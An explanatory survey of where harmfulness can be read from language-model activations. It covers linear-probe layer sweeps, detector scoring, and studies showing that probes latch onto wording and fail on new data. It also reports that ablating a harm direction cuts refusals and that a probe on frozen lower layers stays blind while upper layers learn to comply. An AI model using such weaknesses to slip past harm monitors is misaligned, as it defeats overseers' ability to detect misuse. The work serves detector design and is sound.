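# Where in a language model harmfulness judgments can be read out and relearned

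## Background: layers, probes, frozen layers and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers train most public models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. Many developers also run a detector beside the model, which scores each request and flags the suspicious ones. The model that answers users, and whose traffic the detector screens, is the *guarded model*. The detector can be a second language model that works from the same text, or a much smaller classifier that works from the numbers the guarded model already computes while answering. Those numbers come from a stack of layers, often several dozen, so anyone who builds such a classifier has to choose which layer to use and how much of the stack, if any, to retrain.

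### One request through a transformer

The question "How can I kill a Python process?" is a *hard negative*, researchers' term for a harmless prompt that sounds harmful. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a learned table. Each vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

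The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "process" can come to hold something about "kill" and "Python". A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what was already there, so after layer ℓ the vector at token t is

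h(ℓ, t) = h(0, t) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of [attention output(k, t) + MLP output(k, t)],

where h(0, t) is the vector from the table. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the same equation, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one token after one layer, h(ℓ, t), is an *activation*. A request of 20 tokens passing through 32 layers produces 640 of them. *Depth* means a layer's position in the stack: layer 16 of 32 lies at 50% depth. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, and the reply begins.

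Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no activation before the last token of the request can reflect the whole request. Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the residual stream, information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. A label that is easy to recover at one layer is therefore likely to be easy to recover at neighboring layers.

### Linear probes

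A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached one to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher collects requests labeled harmful or harmless, runs each through the model, saves the activation h at a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that

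score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results; the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

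Probes are small and need little data. A probe for a model with 4,096 entries per vector has 4,097 trainable numbers, while the model has billions. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) fitted their probes on 500 labeled prompts per domain and used another 100 to choose the layer.

A request of T tokens gives T activations at every layer, but the formula takes only one. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared three solutions. One is to use only the last token. They appended a question asking whether the text was harmful and probed the question's final token, which can draw on everything before it through attention. Another is to average the activations over all tokens. This works badly on long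 inputs, since 20 harmful tokens in a document of 2,000 make up 1% of the mean.

The remaining option is to compute a score s(t) at each token and combine the scores afterward. Their version keeps an exponential moving average, EMA(t) = 0.5·s(t) + 0.5·EMA(t−1), starting from zero, and takes its highest value over the request. One token with a score of 1 among zeros yields 0.5, and three in a row yield 0.875, so a short run of suspicious tokens raises the result more than an isolated one. Because only the highest value is used, harmless text in the rest of the document does not lower the result.

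### From a probe to a retrained model

Training a probe leaves every layer of the model *frozen*, meaning that the layers' weights do not change. Fine-tuning instead trains an already trained model further, updating either all of its layers (*full fine-tuning*) or only some of them while the rest stay frozen (*partial fine-tuning*). For detection, the training normally happens on a copy. Cunningham and colleagues copy the guarded model's layers above some branch point and retrain the copies to classify the request. The original layers above that point still generate the answer, and both branches share the computation below it.

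This is why such detectors retrain layers from the top of the stack. Changing layer 1 in a copy of the model changes the activations in every layer above it, so the detector would have to run the entire stack a second time. If only the top k of L layers are changed, the copy can reuse the original model's activations from the layers below, and running it takes roughly k/L of the compute of a full run. For example, retraining the top 4 of 32 layers adds about an eighth to the compute needed to run the model.

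The percentages below compare each detector's computation with the guarded model's own. They come from Cunningham and colleagues where available. Their numbers for the probes without an appended question and for the single retrained layer are illustrative, because the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

| Detector | What trains | What stays frozen | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
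| Linear probe | w and b | The whole model | About 0.1%; about 3% with an appended question |
| Top layer retrained | A copy of the last layer | Every layer below | About 4% |
| Top k layers retrained | Copies of the last k layers | Every layer below those | Grows with k |
| Full fine-tuning | A copy of every layer | Nothing in the copy | About 100% |
| Separate guard model | A smaller language model | Nothing in the guard model | 0.6% to 25%, depending on its size |

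A *guard model* is a separate language model fine-tuned to classify text as harmful or safe, such as the public models Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. Because it doesn't use the guarded model's activations, it needs the most computation of the small options, but it is also the most portable, since the same guard can screen traffic for any model. It can also run in parallel with the guarded model, whereas an appended question needs extra computation on the guarded model itself.

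A developer or customer may also freeze some layers when fine-tuning the guarded model itself rather than a detector, for instance on medical records, in the hope of preserving its refusals. A mistake there changes the behavior of the model that answers users.

### Scoring a detector

Every detector in the table produces a score, and an operator sets a threshold above which the system flags a request. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful requests that score above the threshold, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5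 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC does not depend on how common harmful requests are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its 10,089 flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags only about 1,000 harmless requests, and about 1 flag in 12 is correct. This reduction in false positives helps the people who review the flags, and the users whose harmless requests are blocked, far more than catching all 100 harmful requests would.

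Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. Suppose detector A scores 80% of harmful requests above every harmless one and ranks the other 20% at random. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B scores every harmful request above 90% of the harmless ones and below the other 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches about 80% of the harmful requests and B catches none. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues report a log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false positive rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) instead fixes the false positive rate and compares how much each detector catches, since any detector can catch more by flagging more.

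False positive rates from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments used similar harmless inputs. Cunningham and colleagues included many hard negatives in their harmless test set and expected false positive rates well above those on ordinary traffic. A 1% rate may be good on such a set but poor on everyday requests.

### Decodable, used, controlling

If a probe at layer 16 separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, the label is *decodable* at that layer, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from the activations. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the model *uses* this information when it generates a reply, and whether altering or protecting layer 16 would *control* the reply.

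*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads out, because the two are trained separately. Fitting the probe's weights w does not depend on what later layers do with the activation. To test for use, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by deleting the information and checking whether the output changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for true and false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activation into thousands of component directions and ranked these twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Deleting the same number of components that ranked high only on the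 probe list flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

Decodability can also be useless for locating where a model uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, while the effect of interventions centered on layer 5.

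For harmfulness, the clearest illustration comes from *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), which studied Llama models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. A harmfulness probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 of 32. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had activations on the harmful side of the boundary at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Refusal may be a partly separate signal from harmfulness. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report when it executed layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. The layer-16 score was strongly harmful and necessarily the same both times, because layer 21 comes later. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals did not change.

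The architecture itself creates another difficulty with protecting a layer. If a developer freezes only layer 12 and trains the others, the inputs to layer 12 change, so its activations change too. If the developer instead freezes layers 1 to 12 and trains everything above, the activations at layer 12 stay the same for any prompt. A probe there therefore gives the same scores as before, even if the layers above have learned to answer every harmful request in full.

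### Control tasks and text-only baselines

Even the modest claim that a probe can decode something from a layer needs checking, and researchers have worked on such checks for about as long as on probes. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved almost steadily with depth. In the image network ResNet-50, their error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. They also stressed that no layer adds information about the input. Each layer only transforms what it receives, and deeper layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. The same holds for a language model, where everything a probe could recover about a request is already in the text. Alain and Bengio also found that, in handwritten digit recognition, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

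Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorize. Their *control task* assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging (labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on) with ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer greatly increased memorization but barely improved accuracy on the real task, which is one reason linear probes remain the default.

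Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Which layer "represents" parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's higher accuracy came from easier access to word identity.

Control tasks suit labels for single words, but harmfulness is a property of a whole request, and Belinkov noted that it is less clear how to extend control tasks to such labels. The more common check for harm probes is therefore a *text-only baseline*, a classifier trained on the prompt's text instead of the model's activations. The usual baseline is TF-IDF, which counts each word in the prompt, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and learns one coefficient per word. *Linear Probes Transfer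 from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes it as the same kind of classifier as the probe, with word counts in place of activations. Mishra and colleagues train theirs on exactly the same examples as the probes, so any difference in the results comes from the inputs. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything about harm beyond the wording.

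This baseline check matters most in the early layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle, so a harm probe on an early layer can easily use the words themselves. The baseline's accuracy also depends on the test set. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF does well on some standard safety benchmarks, particularly where the training and test prompts share the same telltale keywords, but loses much of its accuracy when the experimenters hold those keywords out.

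## Layer-by-layer probe sweeps on open models

The weights of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can record activations at every layer. In a *layer sweep*, a researcher records activations for labeled prompts and measures how well a linear probe recovers the label at each layer. The best layer for harmfulness and related labels varies across published sweeps. It is about a third of the way through the model in some and the last layer in others.

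### How a sweep works

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) ran a typical sweep in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. They ran 200 social media posts about self-harm and 200 control posts through a model once each, and saved the last token's activation after every layer. For each layer, they split the posts into five parts, trained a linear probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once (five-fold cross-validation). The average of the five AUROCs is one point on a curve of AUROC against depth, and the layer with the highest point is the "best layer".

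Scores on the training posts would be uninformative. An activation in Llama 3.2-3B has 3,072 entries, and with more entries than posts, a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any labeling of the training set, even a random one. For the same reason, researchers add *regularization*, a penalty on large weights that makes the probe less sensitive to chance patterns in the training set.

Running the model takes most of the compute but happens only once per prompt, and fitting the probes can take very little. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a *mean-difference* probe, whose direction is the average activation of one class minus that of the other.

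### Where the sweeps put the best layer

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets. In all eight combinations, AUROC peaked in the last layer or the one before it. They report these peaks at 93 to 97% of depth, which is consistent with numbering the layers from zero, so that the last of 28 layers is number 27. Peak AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82 on X-Sensitive and between 0.92 and 0.97 on SH-Detection.

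In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They trained one probe per layer on 3,600 samples from a version of the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench that includes jailbreaks, and tested the probes on another 400. Accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. With 400 test samples, the standard error is only 1 to 2 percentage points, so noise can't explain the rise. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found a much earlier plateau. In Llama2-7b, its probes for distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones approached 99% accuracy from about layer 10 of 32.

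Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed a projection across the layers instead of an accuracy. At each layer ℓ they computed a harm direction v(ℓ) by linear discriminant analysis, which takes the mean-difference direction and corrects it for the variation within each class. They then measured the cosine of the angle between this direction and the last token's activation:

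p(ℓ) = h(ℓ)·v(ℓ) / (|h(ℓ)| |v(ℓ)|).

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, p stayed near zero for harmful prompts until about layer 8, then climbed steadily to 0.4 or more in the late layers. For harmless prompts, p stayed flat or oscillated around zero.

Harmfulness may still be readable in the first eight layers despite values near zero, because a small gap between the classes can be enough for a classifier if the spread within them is small too. Mohammad and Bayazıt also trained classifiers on the projections from one third of the layers at a time. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged (100 is perfect). The early third scored 80.4, the middle third 84.2 and the late third 84.9. In Mistral-7B, the middle third scored higher than the late third (84.7 versus 83.8). The best single layer in the Llama model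 scored 85.5, about a point below all layers combined.

Two of their controls make these differences look less impressive. The full method still scored 77.2 with random directions in place of the harm directions, only about 3 points below the early third. Reading the first token instead of the last gave 80.6, even though the first token cannot reflect the rest of the request. Some regularity in the dataset, such as different opening words, probably contributes to all of these numbers.

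*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) divides harmfulness into 55 categories, such as racial hate and employment scams, and trains a probe for each category at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compares probes on the residual stream with probes on the attention output alone. On held-out data from the same source, mean accuracy was 0.90 for the attention output and 0.89 for the residual stream, and both varied little across layers after a dip in the first layers. But each probe had only 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, with 10% of the data used for testing. If the data was split by prompt, each probe was tested on two prompts; if by token, tokens from the same prompt could be in both the training and test sets.

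They then tested the probes under distribution shift, on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and 100 math problems from GSM8K. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65 for the attention output and 0.60 for the residual stream. A detector that labels everything safe would score 0.50. Accuracy now varied with depth. With the attention output, accuracy on the math problems stayed high at most layers, while accuracy on HarmBench was high in the intermediate layers and dropped toward both ends. The five best layers were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, HarmBench accuracy varied erratically from layer to layer, and layer 2 was among the best five.

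A detector can lose much of its accuracy if it reads from a poorly chosen layer. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, swept 12 small models from four families with a mean-difference probe. AUROC averaged 0.975 at the layers that did best on validation data, but in the three Qwen2.5 models it fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that the best depth for its detector also differs between model families. That detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at once. A middle-to-late layer was the best of those tested in LLaMA3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, but in Gemma-4-26B such a layer reached an AUROC of only 0.828, compared with 0.963 at layer 12.

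The main sweeps differ in several settings at once, so comparing their best layers directly says little about any one cause.

| Study | Model | Data | Activation read | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the case studies | Jailbreak attacks | Hidden state at each layer | Later layers |
| *JailbreakLens* | Llama2-7b | Harmful and safe prompts | Hidden state at each layer | Plateau from about 30% of depth |
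| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Four models, 0.6B to 4B | Social media posts | Last token | Last two layers |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary and adversarial prompts | Last token | Late third, narrowly |
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55 harm categories, then HarmBench | All tokens | Flat, then 34 to 75% of depth |

### Why the best depth moves

Bajwa and Poesio used the same model and method throughout and changed only the label and its data. They selected layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and layer 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that a label becomes readable at a later layer when it combines more information. The deception examples differed in one instruction, and the probe read a median of six tokens, whereas the high-stakes examples described whole situations in a median of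 58. This explanation is plausible, but the selected layers exaggerate the contrast because the selection rule picks the earliest of the highest-scoring layers. For deception, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so a probe at layer 20 would have been practically as good.

Harmfulness covers several such labels. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which a prompt's projection passed a threshold. In the Llama model, the average was layer 7 for jailbreaks, layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Jailbreaks passed the threshold earlier than direct requests, so disguising a request doesn't always delay its detection. A sweep over a mixed dataset averages over these categories, so its best layer depends partly on the mix.

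Probe results also depend on the choice of harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common dataset, all end in a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca mostly do not. A classifier that uses only punctuation separates the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before probing. Otherwise, a last-token probe could score well at any layer, and the sweep would show a flat curve unrelated to harm. Using harmless prompts that more closely resemble the harmful ones removes such shortcuts, which should lower probe accuracy most in the early layers.

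Harder data do not always change which layer is best, though. In the self-harm study, each model's best AUROC was 0.14 to 0.22 lower on X-Sensitive than on SH-Detection, but the best layer was still at the top of the stack. Choosing a good layer also does not fix a probe that has learned the wrong thing. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes on the first, middle and last layers of Gemma-3-4b-it all scored above 94% on familiar data and below 39% on new data.

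Results also depend on which tokens a probe reads and how it pools them. In the sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word, so probes on the last token did best. In the high-stakes data, the evidence is spread across the text, and under distribution shift the best probe that averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.687 for the best last-token probe. Llorente-Saguer compared probes that read the last token with probes that take the maximum of each vector entry over the tokens of the request. At the same layer of the same model, the harm directions from the two methods were about 73 degrees apart, although both separated the classes well. A sweep with one kind of pooling is therefore weak evidence about which layer is best for another.

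Regularization can change a score by more than depth does. Mohammad and Bayazıt's method needs an estimate of how thousands of vector entries vary together, and without regularization its F1 in the Llama model dropped from 86.3 to 61.3. A fixed penalty on the weights also restrains a probe less in late layers, because activations in most current transformers grow from layer to layer, and larger activations need smaller weights for the same effect on the score. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used a fixed penalty and did not rescale the activations, so their curves partly reflect different strengths of regularization. On SH-Detection, their probe's AUROC for Llama 3.2-3B peaked at layer 27 of 28, but the distance between the class averages relative to the spread peaked at layer 14. Bajwa and Poesio avoid the problem for their logistic regression probes by first rescaling every entry to the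 same variance.

### How noise picks a winner

Many of these curves are so flat that their highest point means little. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.955 at every layer of a 20-layer model, and a researcher tests it on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.01. The invented values below show every fourth layer on two test sets of this size, and no omitted layer scored higher than the best one shown.

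| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | 0.950 | **0.960** | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.957 |
| Second test set | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.954 | **0.961** | 0.953 |

The researcher would report that harmfulness is most readable at 40% of depth with the first test set and at 80% with the second. Both winning scores are also too high, because the researcher selected the highest score each time. Either layer would average 0.955 on fresh prompts.

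In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested an unsupervised detector on six model variants with 24 layers each. The best layer was 20 in five variants and 10 in the sixth, where layers 10 and 20 differed by less than 0.004 AUROC. Llorente-Saguer chose the layers on the evaluation set and argued that this could not inflate the results much, since AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across all layers. But the best scores of the six variants differed by less than 0.03, so inflation below 0.08 could still affect comparisons between them.

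*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the inflation in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only when the layer was chosen on the test data.

Separate validation data remove this bias but do not make the choice of layer reliable. Llorente-Saguer's later study, on the 12 small models, validated on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, so an AUROC of 0.955 has a standard error of about 0.02. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the layer chosen for Llama-3.1-8B varied between 12 and 23 depending on which prompt types the researcher held out. Comparing two layers on the same prompts helps, because a prompt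 that is hard to classify at one layer is usually hard at the next, and much of the noise cancels. A researcher can resample the prompts many times, recompute the difference between the layers each time, and report every layer that is not clearly worse than the best.

Noise does not explain all of the disagreement. In the self-harm study, AUROCs on X-Sensitive varied by up to 0.05 between folds, so we can't tell whether the last layer or its neighbor is better. But if the best layer were random among 16 to 34 layers, it would not be one of the last two in all eight sweeps.

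Some researchers fix the depth in advance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) probes for malicious inputs at about two thirds of the model's depth, where it describes the distinction as most linearly accessible. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses the middle layer to detect instructions hidden in the data that a model processes. In new applications, the middle layer had the best AUROC in three of six models and was 0.04 below the best in two and 0.08 below it in one. A fixed rule avoids selection bias and usually lowers AUROC only modestly, but the loss of 0.135 in Gemma-4-26B shows that it can fail badly on an unfamiliar model.

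### Readable at a layer, computed elsewhere

A careful sweep can establish the depth from which a particular kind of probe can read a particular label on particular data, but not where the model computes the judgment. Suppose layer 8 computes that a request is harmful and stores this at the word "bomb", and attention copies it to the last token in layer 14. A sweep over the last token would show a jump in probe accuracy at layer 14. The label would stay readable in later layers even if they didn't use it, because the residual stream carries it forward.

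A dip in the curve is equally ambiguous, because a layer can contain information in a form that a particular probe can't use. In the Qwen2.5 layers where Llorente-Saguer's mean-difference probe fell below 0.80, a detector based on the angle of the activation stayed above 0.95.

Interventions often have the most effect at different layers from those a sweep would select. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested 200 jailbreak prompts that the model would normally refuse, deleting the harm direction from one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deleting it where the projection onto it rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, cut the refusal rate from 94.5% to 61%. Deleting it at layer 30, where the projection was near its highest, cut the rate only to 88%, about the same as at layer 4. Bajwa and Poesio added their directions to the activations and measured how far this shifted the model's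 yes-or-no judgment of a transcript. For sycophancy and high-stakes situations, layers 6 to 10 had the largest effect, about ten layers before the best layer for detection. The model's written replies hardly changed in most of these tests, so the early layers' influence on its behavior is less clear.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a sharper split between what probes can read and what affects the output in an image model that counts objects. Tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could read the count accurately from some tokens in the final layer, but those tokens had no influence on the answer.

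A probe at the right layer can still find the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that unregularized linear regression probes recovered their target well, but changing the activation along their directions did not change the network's output as it should. Regularized probes mostly passed this test when the researchers tuned the regularization strength on the interventions themselves.

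*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes probing as a way to shortlist layers, which researchers then test by intervention. Someone who only wants to build a detector can skip the second step, because a detector only has to read the label, whether or not the label affects the model's output. If probe performance is flat across a range of layers, the builder can choose any of them, and testing a few on unfamiliar data is more useful than finding the exact peak.

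## Tests of whether probes read harm or only wording

A probe that separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly may have learned what makes a request harmful, or only that AdvBench is full of words like "bomb" and "hack" while Alpaca has requests for recipes and summaries. Both kinds of probe can produce a high, flat curve in a layer sweep. To tell them apart, researchers have changed the test data, reworded the prompts, and replaced the trained network with an untrained one.

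### Near-perfect accuracy that does not transfer

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues tested probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They built each probe from one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, using the last layer's activations at the last token. Each probe was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was consistently above 98%.

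They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on BeaverTailsEval (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) scored 99.5% on similar data, 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so the probe missed 71% of HarmBench. On Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, it scored 86.0%, wrongly flagging 14%. Larger models did no better. A probe trained on the same data for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct caught 13.0% of HarmBench.

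A badly placed threshold could explain many missed prompts, but probably not all of this result. A probe that generally scored harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag a larger share of the harmful ones at almost any threshold. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

The training data may be partly responsible. Half of these probes were trained on harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions, which are questions, and harmless examples from Alpaca, which are mostly instructions. A probe could separate the two sets by detecting questions, and it would then classify HarmBench prompts as harmless because they are also mostly instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation or train a probe on several harmful and several harmless sources at once, so their experiment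 does not separate the effects of narrow training sets from the limits of probing.

They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which score a prompt by how often its words or short phrases occur in harmful and in harmless prompts. With single words or word pairs, accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%, so vocabulary alone nearly matches the probes. But classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the probes rely on vocabulary.

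### Harmless requests in the wording of harmful ones

A more direct test changes a prompt's meaning but keeps its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while preserving grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They call the results cleaned prompts.

Every cleaned prompt is supposed to be harmless, so low accuracy on these prompts means that the probe called harmless text harmful. On cleaned AdvBench prompts, a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca scored 20.6%, so it flagged 79.4% of them as harmful. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, accuracy on cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37%, for false positive rates of 63% to 92%.

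GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning, and the same Llama probe's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to instructional patterns, meaning the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets. They also found that the probes depend on trigger words. The probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which are hard negatives.

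The researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts, so a probe that labels nearly all unfamiliar prompts harmless would also score 96%. The HarmBench results suggest that these probes tend to do this. The training data also contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training did not push the probes to ignore that phrasing. The high false positive rates would be a problem for an operator, but they do not show that the activations lack a better signal.

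Switching to logistic regression or a small neural network did not help much, as both also scored only about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts in Gemma-3-4b-it. Probes on base models failed on new data about as badly as probes on the instruction-tuned versions, so safety training neither causes the problem nor fixes it.

When asked to classify prompts by safety, three of the models themselves correctly labeled 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly as harmless. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to extract it. They did not report how the models classified the cleaned prompts, where word cues are weaker, so it is less certain how far that understanding extends.

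### The same failure at three depths

The main experiments all probe the last layer. To check whether probes would do better at another depth, Wang and colleagues trained them on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca at the first, middle and last layers and tested them on AdvBench.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
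| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

They emphasize that every layer fails. The first-layer results also support this view, since 94% to 98% accuracy right after the embedding means that familiar data take very little computation to separate. However, the middle and last layers caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of AdvBench than the first layer in all three models, and sampling noise with about 500 test prompts is only around 2 points. Depth may therefore help on new data, although a probe can also gain accuracy on an all-harmful test set by flagging more prompts of every kind. Testing three layers with a single training pair cannot rule out that another depth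 would work much better.

### High scores from untrained networks

If a probe needs only the words, it should work even on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose an untrained layer does little more than average the random vectors e(x) that its table assigns to the T tokens of a request:

h = (1/T) · [e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(x_T)].

The product in the probe's score is then

w·h = (1/T) · [w·e(x₁) + w·e(x₂) + … + w·e(x_T)].

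Each token adds a fixed amount, w·e(x), to the probe's score regardless of the surrounding text, so the probe is a word-count classifier. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so training can set the amounts for many words almost independently.

Maruyama and Pace reported scores of this kind in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They describe the post as exploratory, and the page carries an automated rejection notice citing the site's rule against text written or edited with language models. The notice contains no assessment of the experiments, but the results deserve less weight than those of a finished paper.

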